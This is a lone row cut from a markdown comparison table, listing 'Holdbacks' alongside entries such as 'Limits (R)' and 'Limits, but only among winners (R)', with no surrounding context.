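| Holdbacks | – | – | Limits (R) | – | Limits, but only among winners (R) |
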